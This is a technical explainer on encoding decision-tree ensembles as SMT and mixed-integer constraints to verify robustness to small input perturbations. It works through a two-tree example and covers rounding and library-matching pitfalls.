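# Encoding decision trees as linear-arithmetic constraints for robustness queries, and the limits of exact verification

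## Tree ensembles, robustness questions and exact solvers

A decision tree is a model that predicts by putting an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is below 140. A tree ensemble is a set of such trees whose outputs are added or averaged into one prediction. The two common kinds, gradient-boosted trees and random forests, are widely used. Like neural networks, they sometimes change their answer when the input changes very slightly. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) show that barely visible colour shifts, of about 3 on a 256-step scale, changed a boosted traffic-sign model's output from an 80 km/h limit to a 30 km/h limit.

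Robustness verification means trying to prove that no such change exists near a given input, or else to find one. Tree ensembles are well suited to this because they consist only of comparisons and additions. A short program can rewrite the whole model as linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and a general-purpose solver can then reason about every input at once.

### From threshold tests to a score

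Each internal node of a tree compares one feature (one of the numbers that make up the input) with a fixed threshold. The input starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test result, and ends in a leaf. The leaf holds a number, the leaf weight, which is the tree's output. For a boosted model with trees D₁, …, Dᵣ, the output on an input x is the sum

score(x) = D₁(x) + D₂(x) + … + Dᵣ(x).

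In a two-class model, the sign of the score gives the class. With more classes, a boosted model has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class whose group has the highest score.

Random forests differ from boosted models in their training more than in their arithmetic. Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree mainly to the errors of the earlier ones. According to Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, a forest trains its trees independently, each on a random part of the features, and typically combines their outputs by majority vote. Voting fits the formula above if every leaf has a weight of +1 or −1 according to its class, because the sign of the sum then gives the majority. Averaging fits too, since dividing by the number of trees doesn't change the sign, though if the leaves hold probabilities, one half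 must first be subtracted from each. This is why Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, can treat forests and boosted models with one method.

The score is a step function that stays constant while the input moves between thresholds and jumps when the input crosses one. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one interval per feature. To compute the box, we start at the root with the whole number line for every feature and walk down to the leaf. Each test on the way cuts only one interval.

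### A model with two trees

The following model has two features, x1 and x2, and is small enough to solve by hand.

```
Tree A
x1 < 5 ?
├── true:  x2 < 3 ?
│          ├── true:   −3     (leaf A1)
│          └── false:  −2     (leaf A2)
└── false: +1                 (leaf A3)

Tree B
x1 < 3.5 ?
├── true:  +1                 (leaf B1)
└── false: x2 < 4 ?
           ├── true:   −2     (leaf B2)
           └── false:  +0.5   (leaf B3)
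```

| Leaf | Interval for x1 | Interval for x2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | x1 < 5 | x2 < 3 | −3 |
| A2 | x1 < 5 | x2 ≥ 3 | −2 |
| A3 | x1 ≥ 5 | any | +1 |
| B1 | x1 < 3.5 | any | +1 |
| B2 | x1 ≥ 3.5 | x2 < 4 | −2 |
| B3 | x1 ≥ 3.5 | x2 ≥ 4 | +0.5 |

The input (4, 2) lands in A1 in tree A, with weight −3, because 4 is below 5 and 2 is below 3. In tree B, it lands in B2, with weight −2, because 4 is not below 3.5 and 2 is below 4. The score is −5, so the class is negative.

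A choice of one leaf from every tree is a leaf combination, and here there are nine. A combination is feasible if some input reaches all of its leaves at once, that is, if the boxes overlap. The scores are:

| | B1 (+1) | B2 (−2) | B3 (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 (−3)** | −2 | −5 | infeasible |
| **A2 (−2)** | −1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| **A3 (+1)** | infeasible | −1 | +1.5 |

Picking the highest-scoring leaf in each tree separately gives A3 and B1, with a total of +2. No input can reach both leaves, because x1 would have to be at least 5 and below 3.5. The trees share features, so the leaf reached in one limits which leaves can be reached in the other, and a method that ignores this can report robustness violations that do not exist. The only reachable pair with a positive score is A3 and B3, which requires x1 ≥ 5 and x2 ≥ 4.

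### What a robustness query asks

"Slightly" needs a measure. Most work on tree ensembles uses the L∞ distance, the largest change in any single feature:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

Under this measure, every feature may move by up to ε at the same time, so the inputs within distance ε of x fill a square in two dimensions and a hypercube in more. This region is a box, so it is easy to intersect with the leaves' boxes. A single ε makes sense only if the features have comparable scales. Chen and colleagues rescale theirs to run from 0 to 1.

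The local robustness query is then whether, for a given input x and distance ε, any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε gets a different predicted class. If no such x′ exists, the model is robust at x for that ε. Otherwise, any such x′ is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the model on it.

The minimal perturbation, often written r*, is the smallest distance an input must move for its class to change. In the example, moving from (4, 2) to the positive region means raising x1 by 1 and x2 by 2. The distance is the larger of these changes, so r* = 2. A local query returns no at ε = 1.9 and yes at ε = 2, with (5, 4) as the counterexample. Papers differ on whether a distance of exactly ε counts. Einziger and colleagues define robustness over distances strictly below ε, so by their definition the example is still robust at ε = 2.

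A solver for the yes-or-no question can also find r* by binary search over ε. Each step runs the solver at the midpoint of the current range and keeps the half in which the answer switches from no to yes. Chen and colleagues use ten steps per input.

Each robustness query concerns one input, so researchers evaluate a model by running the query on a whole test set and counting the results. Verified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within ε alters the class. Chen and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2 on a boosted model for handwritten digits, with 200 trees and special training for robustness. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses a closely related measure, adversarial accuracy, to compare training methods. Einziger and colleagues count robust inputs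 whether or not the original prediction was correct, so a model that gives every input the same class would get a perfect score despite being mostly useless.

Verified accuracy, even when high, covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen test inputs. A whole-domain query instead checks whether a property holds for every input the model can receive, for instance that a higher income never lowers a credit score. This gives a stronger guarantee but requires searching a much larger space.

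### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Testing a model on many perturbed inputs usually takes less computation than exact verification. The inputs can also be chosen by an attack, an algorithm that searches for a small change that flips the class. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust by producing a counterexample, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that none exists. Dijkstra (1972) made the same point about software in *The Humble Programmer*, writing that testing is good at showing that bugs are present but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

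In the two-tree model, for example, varying x1 alone from (4, 2) gives scores of −5, −2 and −1, and varying x2 alone gives −5, −4 and −1.5. None of these is positive, so a tester who changes one feature at a time would find no failure at any distance, though one exists at distance 2. Random sampling does little better near the boundary. At ε = 2.1, the failing region covers about 0.6% of the allowed square, and a hundred uniformly random points miss it more often than not. This model has only two features, while real models often have hundreds.

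Attacks on neural networks often follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, but tree ensembles are step functions and have no useful gradient. Attacks that only query the model's output can also get stuck on the jagged boundary between classes. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, compared the changes found by four attacks with the exact minimum, using a boosted model for handwritten digits with 200 trees per class. Their own attack, which moves from one leaf combination to a neighbouring one, found changes about twice as large as the minimum. The other three found changes 4, 8 and 14 times as large as the minimum.

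An attack therefore gives an upper bound on r*. The bound may be close to the true value or far above it, and one cannot tell which from the attack's output. In 2019 experiments by Chen and colleagues, an attack on a small breast-cancer model found an average distance of 0.221, where the exact figure was 0.210. On a web-spam model, the same attack found 0.027, where the exact figure was 0.00076, about 35 times smaller.

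### SMT solvers and MILP solvers

Proving robustness requires a method that accounts for every input in the region. The two main methods use general-purpose solvers that existed long before they were applied to trees.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be made true. The formulas used here belong to linear real arithmetic, which joins linear equations and inequalities over real variables with "and", "or" and "not". One part of the solver treats each inequality as a true/false variable and searches for an assignment that satisfies the logic. Another part, the theory solver, checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once. For linear real arithmetic, the theory solver usually runs a variant of the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs, as Monniaux (2016) explains in *A Survey of Satisfiability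 Modulo Theory*. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the theory solver as handling the "ands" and the logical search as handling the "ors".

A small example from the introductory article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* shows the loop. The formula is "not a ≥ 3, and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)". Replacing the two inequalities with p and q gives "not p, and (p or q)". The search proposes p false and q true. The theory solver rejects this because no number is below 3 and at least 5, and the solver adds the clause "p or not q". Now no assignment works, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The loop must end because a formula has finitely many inequalities, and only finitely many clauses can be learned about them. Modern solvers also check partial assignments, so they can abandon branches that cannot succeed early. To check robustness, one gives the solver the model together with the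 claim that a counterexample exists. An "unsatisfiable" result proves robustness, and a satisfying assignment contains the counterexample.

A MILP (mixed-integer linear program) solver looks for the best solution instead of any solution, which suits the search for r* directly. It minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, often 0 or 1. The standard method is branch and bound. Suppose the task is to minimise 3a + 4b subject to 2a + 3b ≥ 2, where a and b must each be 0 or 1. The solver first drops the whole-number restriction. The resulting LP relaxation is easy to solve, and its optimum is a = 0, b = 2/3, with a value of about 2.67. The true minimum cannot be lower than that. Since b is fractional, the solver branches on it. With b = 0, the constraint forces a = 1, which gives a value of 3. With b = 1, the value is at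 least 4 whatever a is, so the solver discards that branch, and the answer is 3. Solvers add many refinements, such as cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing whole-number ones. The speed of the search depends heavily on how close the relaxation's bounds are to the true optimum.

### Exact and bounding verifiers

Given enough time, an exact verifier always returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. SMT and MILP solvers can both serve as exact verifiers for tree ensembles. The problem is NP-complete in general, so a query may reach a preset time limit before the solver finishes. Such a timeout is not evidence for or against robustness. Counting timeouts as failures understates a model's robustness, and leaving them out of the average can distort the estimate in either direction.

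A bounding verifier gives up exactness for speed. It computes a lower bound on r* and guarantees that the class does not change within that distance. A bound of at least ε proves robustness at ε, but a smaller one leaves the query undecided, because r* itself may still exceed ε. Urban and Miné call such methods sound but incomplete, and their warnings may be false alarms. On the web-spam model, the bounding method of Chen and colleagues guaranteed an average distance of 0.0005, which is much closer to the exact 0.00076 than the attack's 0.027 is. Their 78% for handwritten digits also comes from this method, so it is a lower bound. The other 22% consists of misclassified inputs, inputs with real counterexamples nearby and inputs the method could not decide.

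Exact verification also guarantees less than its name suggests. Urban and Miné point out that complete methods for neural networks usually prove properties over the real numbers, while the deployed program rounds. In a tree ensemble, comparing a feature with a threshold introduces no rounding, but adding several hundred leaf weights does, so a score very near zero can have one sign in exact arithmetic and the other in the running program. The solver may round as well. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced a mode that solves MILPs with rational coefficients without numerical tolerances or rounding errors, which addresses the solver's rounding but not the model's. Monniaux considers bugs likely in any highly optimised solver and suggests having a simpler, independent program recheck the proof. A counterexample can be checked by running the model on it.

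## Turning trees and leaf weights into linear-arithmetic formulas

An SMT solver takes a formula, so the first step is to write each tree as a formula that relates the input features to a variable w for the tree's output. The formula should hold exactly when w is the weight of the leaf that the input reaches. Three published encodings do this in different ways.

### Three encodings of one tree

VeriGB, the tool that Einziger and colleagues built for boosted models, lists the leaves as alternatives. For each leaf l, a formula π(l) joins all the tests on the path to l with the equation w = W, where W is the leaf weight. Where the path takes the "false" branch, the formula contains the negated test. The whole tree D is then the "or" of its leaves:

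Π(D) = π(l₁) ∨ π(l₂) ∨ … ∨ π(lₖ).

For tree A of the two-tree example, this gives:

```
   (x1 < 5        and  x2 < 3        and  wA = −3)
or (x1 < 5        and  not (x2 < 3)  and  wA = −2)
or (not (x1 < 5)                     and  wA = +1)
```

Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model*, write the tree as a set of rules that must all hold, one per path:

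```
    (if  x1 < 5 and x2 < 3,        then  wA = −3)
and (if  x1 < 5 and not (x2 < 3),  then  wA = −2)
and (if  not (x1 < 5),             then  wA = +1)
```

The third encoding keeps the shape of the tree. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, a study of models that predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes, turns each tree into one nested if-then-else term:

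```
wA = if(x1 < 5,  if(x2 < 3, −3, −2),  +1)
```

A short recursive function produces this term. At a leaf, it returns the weight. At an internal node, it calls itself on the two branches and returns if(test, left, right), where left and right are the results of those calls.

For any input, all three encodings allow only one value of w, the tree's output. This is because the input either passes or fails the test at each internal node, so it meets the conditions of exactly one path. In the "or" form, every alternative but one contains a false condition, and the remaining one forces w to equal the weight of the leaf reached. In the "and" form, every rule but one has a false premise and holds for any w, and the remaining rule forces w to equal that same weight. The nested term takes the same branches as the tree and ends at the same weight.

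A verifier needs this equivalence in both directions. Counterexamples are genuine if every solution of the formula matches a run of the tree. An "unsatisfiable" result covers every input only if every run of the tree also matches a solution. Einziger and colleagues' lemmas cover the first direction, and the second follows from the same fact that each input takes exactly one path through the tree.

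The encodings fail in different ways. If a faulty parser drops leaf A3, the "or" form has no alternative left for inputs with x1 ≥ 5, so the solver treats those inputs as impossible and may return a false proof of robustness. In the "and" form, the missing rule leaves wA unconstrained for those inputs, so the solver can assign it any value and may return a counterexample that the real model doesn't reproduce. The second error is much easier to catch, because anyone can run the counterexample on the real model. A nested term can't lose a leaf this way, since every "if" needs both branches.

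Formula size matters less. A full tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves, so each path-based form contains 160 tests, while the nested form contains each of the 31 tests once. In every form, the length grows in proportion to the number of trees, and Sato and colleagues point out that the number of paths in a tree doubles with each extra level of depth. Kumar's main model, with 100 trees of depth 5, has 2,380 leaves out of a possible 3,200. Solvers usually rewrite nested terms anyway, replacing if(c, a, b) with a new variable v and the rules "if c, then v = a" and "if not c, then v = b", which brings the nested form close to that of Sato and colleagues.

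### From trees to a robustness query

To encode the ensemble, we join the tree formulas with "and" and add one equation for the score:

out = w₁ + w₂ + … + wᵣ.

The tree formulas share feature variables, so the solver cannot combine leaves that no single input can reach together. For a random forest that averages its trees' outputs, the right-hand side is also divided by the number of trees, r. The equation stays linear because r is a constant.

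Next come the allowed inputs. If x is the original input and x′ the perturbed one, an L∞ distance of at most ε means two bounds per feature:

xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε.

The last part is the negated property, the claim that a counterexample exists. In the two-tree example the original class is negative, so a counterexample is an input in the box with a positive score. For the original input (4, 2) and ε = 1.5, the complete query is as follows, with x1 and x2 now standing for the perturbed input:

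```
    2.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 5.5  and  0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 3.5             (ε-box)
and wA = if(x1 < 5,    if(x2 < 3, −3, −2),  +1)     (tree A)
and wB = if(x1 < 3.5,  +1,  if(x2 < 4, −2, +0.5))   (tree B)
and out = wA + wB                                   (score)
and out > 0                                         (negated property)
```

Here "unsatisfiable" means that the model is robust at (4, 2) for ε = 1.5.

Sato and colleagues write the general pattern as F = F_M ∧ ¬φ ∧ ρ, where F_M is the model, φ the property and ρ the set of allowed inputs. If F is unsatisfiable, no allowed input violates φ (the paper mistakenly says "satisfies"). Other choices of φ and ρ give other queries. For a house-price model, they let ρ contain the full range of each feature in the training data, which makes it a whole-domain query. One of their properties is that a living area of 7,000 or more implies a price of at least 500,000.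 Its negation is "area ≥ 7,000 and out < 500,000", where out is the predicted price.

For models that predict a number, Einziger and colleagues check whether the output can change by δ or more. Running the model once gives the original output as a constant c, so the negated property is "out ≥ c + δ or out ≤ c − δ".

When a property compares several inputs, the formula needs a copy of the model for each. Kumar uses two copies to check directly that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use three in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* to search for places where the output jumps and then jumps back as one feature rises slightly. A local robustness query needs only one copy, because the class of the original input is already known.

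VeriGB's formula allows distances up to and including ε, so at ε = 2 it has a solution for the two-tree model, even though that model is robust under the strict definition in the same paper. Einziger and colleagues probably intended the inclusive bound, since they describe ε = 3 as allowing each pixel value to change by at most 3. Under the strict definition, whole-number pixel values could then change by at most 2.

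### Several classes

A boosted model with c classes has c scores, out₁ to out_c. VeriGB's encoding adds a variable arg for the predicted class and relates it to the scores like this:

⋁ⱼ ( arg = j ↔ ⋀ₖ outⱼ > outₖ ), with j and k both running from 1 to c.

The formula does not work as printed, and Einziger and colleagues left it unchanged in the conference version. Because k also takes the value j, the inner "and" includes outⱼ > outⱼ, which is never true. Each bracket then reduces to "arg is not j", and the outer "or" requires only that arg differ from at least one class. Every value of arg meets this condition, so the formula doesn't constrain the predicted class.

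Adding the condition k ≠ j corrects the formula for two classes. With three or more, the outer "or" must also become an "and". Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 have scores 3, 2 and 1. The bracket for class 2 then reduces to "arg is not 2", so arg = 3 satisfies it, and the "or" makes the whole formula true even though class 1 has the highest score. If every comparison is strict, an input with two equal top scores has no class, so the search excludes it. Einziger and colleagues propose breaking ties by class index, which means using ≥ in place of > for some pairs of classes.

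The slip probably had no effect on their experiments, because VeriGB splits the problem into queries that don't need arg. If the model assigns class a to the original input, the tool runs one query for each rival class q:

Is there an x′ in the ε-box with out_q > out_a?

The model is robust at x if all c − 1 queries are unsatisfiable. The traffic-sign model has 43 classes, so there are 42 queries. If the rival q scores higher than a, then a is no longer the top class, even if a third class scores higher than q.

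Einziger and colleagues introduced the split so that the queries could run in parallel, which is hard to do with a single SMT formula. As soon as one query finds a counterexample, the tool stops the others. The split also allows smaller formulas, since each query depends only on the trees of classes a and q. For a digit model with ten classes and 100 trees per class, each query depends on 200 of the 1,000 trees.

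### Pruning, other distances and whole-number features

In a local query, most leaves of a deep tree may lie too far from the original input to matter. VeriGB deletes every leaf whose box does not intersect the ε-box. Einziger and colleagues prove that the pruned query has a solution exactly when the original does, because a deleted alternative contradicts the ε-box and so could never be true. For the same reason, we can drop a deleted leaf's rule from the "and" form and replace an "if" in the nested form with its only remaining branch.

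Under the L∞ distance, pruning needs no solver. While writing out the tree, the encoder compares each test on the path with the allowed interval for that feature and drops the leaf if the two don't overlap. In the example at ε = 1.5, leaf B3 requires x2 ≥ 4, but the box ends at 3.5, so the encoder drops B3 and tree B shrinks to if(x1 < 3.5, +1, −2). At ε = 0.9, only leaf A1 of tree A remains. The score is then at most −3 + 1 = −2, which proves robustness without search. At ε = 2, every leaf remains. Pruning helps most when ε is small, and a whole-domain query gains little or nothing from it.

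VeriGB's method also works for any other distance that linear constraints can express. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all features. To encode it, we introduce a variable dᵢ for each feature, with dᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ − xᵢ and dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and require d₁ + d₂ + … ≤ ε. Pruning then compares ε with the L1 distance from x to the leaf's box.

The L1 constraint limits the total change across all features, so two leaves can each be within reach but not both at once. Pruning one leaf at a time can't detect this. In the example at ε = 2, leaf A3 is at L1 distance 1 from (4, 2) and leaf B3 is at distance 2, so pruning keeps both. Reaching them together takes a distance of 3, so the solver has to rule out the pair. The Euclidean distance involves squares, which puts it outside linear arithmetic.

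Features such as pixel values can only be whole numbers, and VeriGB restricts x′ᵢ accordingly. Without this restriction, proofs would remain valid, because the real numbers include the whole numbers, but some counterexamples would be false. For example, a leaf combination that requires 4.2 ≤ x < 4.8 is feasible for a real x but not for a pixel. Whole-number variables usually force a solver to do extra branching, but under the L∞ distance an encoder can avoid this by rounding the bounds. For a whole number x, the test x < 4.5 means x ≤ 4, and its negation means x ≥ 5. Once all bounds are whole numbers, every nonempty interval contains a whole number.

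### Why choosing leaves is the hard part

Linear real arithmetic allows constraints such as 3x1 + 2x2 ≤ 7, and solvers need the simplex algorithm to handle many of them at once. Tree ensembles use very little of this power, as the solver design in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) makes clear. The solver first gives every sum in the formula its own variable and stores the defining equations in a fixed table. Every other constraint is then a bound on a single variable.

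In the two-tree query, the tests and the ε-box are already bounds on x1 and x2. The leaf weights are bounds on wA and wB, since wA = −3 means wA ≥ −3 and wA ≤ −3. The only sum is out = wA + wB, so the table has a single row, and no feature appears in it. More trees make the row longer but don't add rows. A query about a rival class also needs just one row, for the difference between the two scores. (The L1 distance is an exception, because its budget puts the features into the table as well.)

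Once the solver has chosen a leaf from every tree, little work remains. For each feature, it compares the highest lower bound with the lowest upper bound, and the leaves are compatible if no feature's bounds conflict. With 100 trees of depth 5, this means checking at most 500 tests and then adding 100 weights. A single tree requires no compatibility check across trees, and Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that verifies one in linear time.

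The difficulty is the number of possible leaf combinations. Sato and colleagues give the example of 100 trees with two leaves each, which have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The exact feature values affect the result only by determining which tests pass, so some encodings, called pseudo-Boolean, drop the real variables and keep only true/false ones.

Solvers have two ways to avoid going through the combinations one by one, and both take little computation. The first is propagation. Once x1 ≥ 5 holds, the solver can immediately mark x1 < 3.5 as false in every tree where that test occurs. The second is learning from conflicts. When two bounds contradict each other, the solver records only those two as the reason, and the resulting clause excludes every leaf combination that contains both, which can be an enormous number in a large ensemble. Dutertre and de Moura reported large improvements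 from keeping these reasons as small as possible. They also made undoing a choice fast, since the solver only has to restore the old bounds.

### Solving the two-tree example

The order in which a solver tries the leaves depends on its heuristics. One possible run at ε = 1.5, after pruning has removed B3, takes the leaves of tree A from left to right:

| Leaf of tree A | What out > 0 then requires | Outcome |
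|---|---|---|
| A1 (wA = −3) | wB > 3 | No leaf of tree B has such a weight |
| A2 (wA = −2) | wB > 2 | No leaf of tree B has such a weight |
| A3 (wA = +1) | wB > −1 | Only B1 (+1) qualifies, but B1 needs x1 < 3.5 and A3 needs x1 ≥ 5 |

The solver derives the middle column from the row out = wA + wB. If out must be positive and wA is −3, then wB must exceed 3. The weights alone rule out the first two leaves. The third could give a score of +2, but the lower bound on x1 is above the upper bound, which the solver detects by comparing the two numbers. No leaf of tree A remains, so the query is unsatisfiable and the model is robust at (4, 2) for ε = 1.5.

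At ε = 2 the box is 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 6 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4. Leaf B3 is not pruned because x2 = 4 lies on the edge of the box. A1 and A2 fail as before, since the highest weight in tree B is still +1. With A3, both B1 and B3 now have a high enough weight. B1 leads to the same conflict over x1, so the solver tries B3, which requires x1 ≥ 3.5 and x2 ≥ 4. Together with A3 and the ε-box, this leaves the consistent bounds 5 ≤ x1 ≤ 6 and x2 = 4, and the score is 1 + 0.5 = +1.5.

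The solver still has to pick a point. In the design by Dutertre and de Moura, every variable starts at 0. When a new bound excludes a feature's current value in this example, the solver moves the feature to that bound, so it returns x1 = 5 and x2 = 4. Another solver might return (5.7, 4), which is an equally valid counterexample to the query at ε = 2.

### Matching the deployed model

A proof about the formula applies to the deployed program only if the two compute the same function. Small details of the software library can make them differ. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, takes the "yes" branch when a feature is strictly below the threshold, whereas Chandra and colleagues define their trees with ≤. The choice matters only for inputs exactly on a threshold, but the nearest counterexamples tend to be there. If we replace every < with ≤ in the two-tree model, the input (5,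 4) moves to leaves A2 and B2, with a score of −4. The query at ε = 2 then has no solution.

Rounding the input can also change which branch it takes. XGBoost converts all data to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits. In the library's tutorial *XGBoost from JSON*, Stevenson trains a small model on dates written as numbers, and its only test is x < 20180132. In exact arithmetic, the date 20180131 passes. A 32-bit float can't represent that number, so XGBoost rounds it up to 20180132, and the test fails. A formula in exact arithmetic would therefore send this date to the wrong leaf.

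Kumar deals with this by converting the thresholds, leaf weights and features to 32-bit values. Each value is a ratio of two integers, so an SMT solver can store it exactly. But the perturbed input is still a real variable in the formula. This is mostly harmless for proofs, because the real numbers in the ε-box include all the 32-bit values there. The exception is an input inside the box that rounds to a value just outside it, as 20180131 does if the box ends at that date. The encoder can prevent this by extending the box to include the rounded endpoints.

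The solver may return a counterexample that lies between two 32-bit values. Strict inequalities make this more likely. Dutertre and de Moura replace x1 < 5 with x1 ≤ 5 − δ, treat δ as an unspecified small positive number during the search, and choose a small enough value for it at the end. The solver might then return 4.999999999, which a 32-bit program rounds to 5, so the input no longer satisfies x1 < 5. Choosing a different point from the same leaf combination often solves the problem.

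After the conversion, the comparisons are exact. *FLInt* (2022), a method for running random forests on devices without floating-point hardware, carries out the tests correctly with integer operations. This works because the bit patterns of positive floating-point numbers, read as integers, have the same order as the numbers themselves. Negative numbers need separate handling.

Adding the leaf weights is not exact, but one can bound the error. *TAO* (2025), which concerns the checking of neural-network computations, states the standard model: a 32-bit addition returns the true sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most 2⁻²⁴. In a sum of r leaf weights, each weight goes through at most r − 1 additions, so the total error is at most about

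(r − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|w₁| + … + |wᵣ|).

For 100 trees with weights no larger than 0.5 in size, this comes to just under 0.0003. A verifier can therefore allow for rounding by replacing out > 0 with out > −0.0003. If the query is still unsatisfiable, the rounded score can't be positive. However, some queries with scores very close to zero will return counterexamples that the program doesn't reproduce.

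This bound holds for any order of addition, which is useful because the rounded sum can depend on the order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on neural networks, proves that an interval computed for one order can fail to contain the result of another. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, instead make their verifier copy the program's rounding. The verifier uses 32-bit numbers and adds the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, to match the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost. They note that other libraries may use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output before adding. The verifier would have to be changed to match those libraries.

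Omitting a constant can change scores far more than rounding does. XGBoost adds a base score to the sum of the leaf weights but doesn't store it with the trees, so an encoder that reads only the trees shifts every score by the same amount. According to the *Intercept* page of XGBoost's documentation, the library has been able to estimate the base score from the training data since version 2.0.0. For a two-class model, XGBoost stores the base score as a probability p, and the encoder must add log(p / (1 − p)) to the sum of the leaf weights. This term is zero when p = 0.5, so an encoder that ignores the base score can work on some models and fail on others.

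In Stevenson's tutorial, for example, the exported leaf weight for the earliest date is +0.514, but the model's score is −0.179. The difference of −0.693 is the log-odds of the positive class in the training data, where 6 of 18 examples are positive. An encoding that omitted this base score would give the input the wrong class. The tutorial's comment below the output is "All equal", although none of the values match.

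In the two-tree model, a base score of +1.5 would reduce the minimal perturbation from 2 to 1, because A3 with B2 would then have a positive score. A base score of −1.6 would make the positive class unreachable.

The exported file in the tutorial also specifies which branch each test takes when the feature's value is missing. The three encodings don't cover this case because a real-valued variable always has a value. A whole-domain proof therefore doesn't apply to inputs with missing values unless the encoder adds a true/false variable for each feature to mark whether it is missing.

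Kumar ran every counterexample through the actual XGBoost model and confirmed that the scores agreed. This check can catch encoding errors that create false counterexamples, but not errors that remove real ones, because an "unsatisfiable" result gives no counterexample to run. To look for those errors, one can fix the input in the formula to a known point and compare the resulting score with the model's output. Kumar did this kind of comparison for another type of tree-based model, using 20 test samples, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹². Inputs exactly on thresholds would be a stricter test, because an encoding that confuses < with ≤ is wrong only on those inputs.

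## The same question as a mixed-integer program

The SMT queries above fix ε in advance and return yes or no. A MILP solver can search for the minimal perturbation itself. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, published the standard formulation for two-class ensembles three years before VeriGB. They state the problem as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) ≠ class(x),

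where d is a distance. The same paper proves the problem NP-complete, so no formulation can make every instance easy.

The program has variables for the test results but not for the perturbed input x′, because the score depends only on which tests x′ passes. The solver chooses the results, and we work out x′ from them afterwards.

### Test variables and leaf variables

Each distinct test gets a variable p, which is 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 if it fails. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. Kumar's main model, with 2,380 leaves in 100 trees, needs at most 2,280 test variables, since a binary tree has one fewer internal node than leaves.

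Tests on the same feature depend on each other: an input with x1 < 3.5 also has x1 < 5. If a feature has thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, the ordering constraints are

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.

These constraints reduce the 2ᴷ possible settings to K + 1, one for each interval the thresholds create. An SMT solver doesn't need them because it derives the same implications by comparing the thresholds.

Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, which should be 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. In every tree, the leaf variables add up to 1. Every internal node with test variable p adds two inequalities:

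(sum of the leaf variables on its "true" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of the leaf variables on its "false" side).

The first inequality sets every leaf variable on the "true" side to zero when p is 0, and the second does the same on the "false" side when p is 1. Kantchelian and colleagues write equalities at the root, but these already follow from the inequalities because the leaf variables on the two sides add up to 1.

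The program lets the leaf variables be continuous, since its constraints force each one to 0 or 1 once every p is 0 or 1. The inequality at the root sets all leaf variables on one side to 0. The inequality at the next node on the other side does the same for one of that node's branches, and so on down the tree until a single leaf remains. Its variable must be 1, because the leaf variables sum to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues keep the leaf variables continuous so that branch and bound has fewer variables to branch on. Chandra and colleagues, who reuse the encoding, note that 0/1 leaf variables would also be correct but would make the problem harder.

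Some solvers now detect such variables automatically. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* describes a detector for continuous variables that must take integer values once the other variables do. Solvers can use this property to derive stronger cutting planes. On a standard benchmark set, the detector found the property in 18.8% of variables, versus 3.3% for older methods. It should detect the leaf variables when the score is the objective, because their constraints are then sums over nested groups of leaves. A score constraint with fractional leaf weights does not fit this pattern.

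The score constraint is the last one. If the original class is negative, it reads

v₁l₁ + v₂l₂ + … ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all leaves of all trees, lᵢ is a leaf variable and vᵢ is that leaf's weight. If the original class is positive, the sign flips. A MILP has no strict inequalities, so a score of exactly zero counts as a changed class here. A model with several classes again needs one program per rival class, and r* is the smallest of their results.

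### Distances as fixed costs

Moving a feature within an interval between thresholds changes no test result. The cheapest way to put feature k in a given interval is therefore to leave it at xₖ, if the interval contains xₖ, or else to move it to the nearer end. Each interval has a fixed cost, which we can compute before the solver starts. For the input (4, 2) in the two-tree model, the costs are:

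| Interval | L0 | L1 | L2 (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 < 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3.5 ≤ x1 < 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 ≥ 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 < 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 ≤ x2 < 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 ≥ 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

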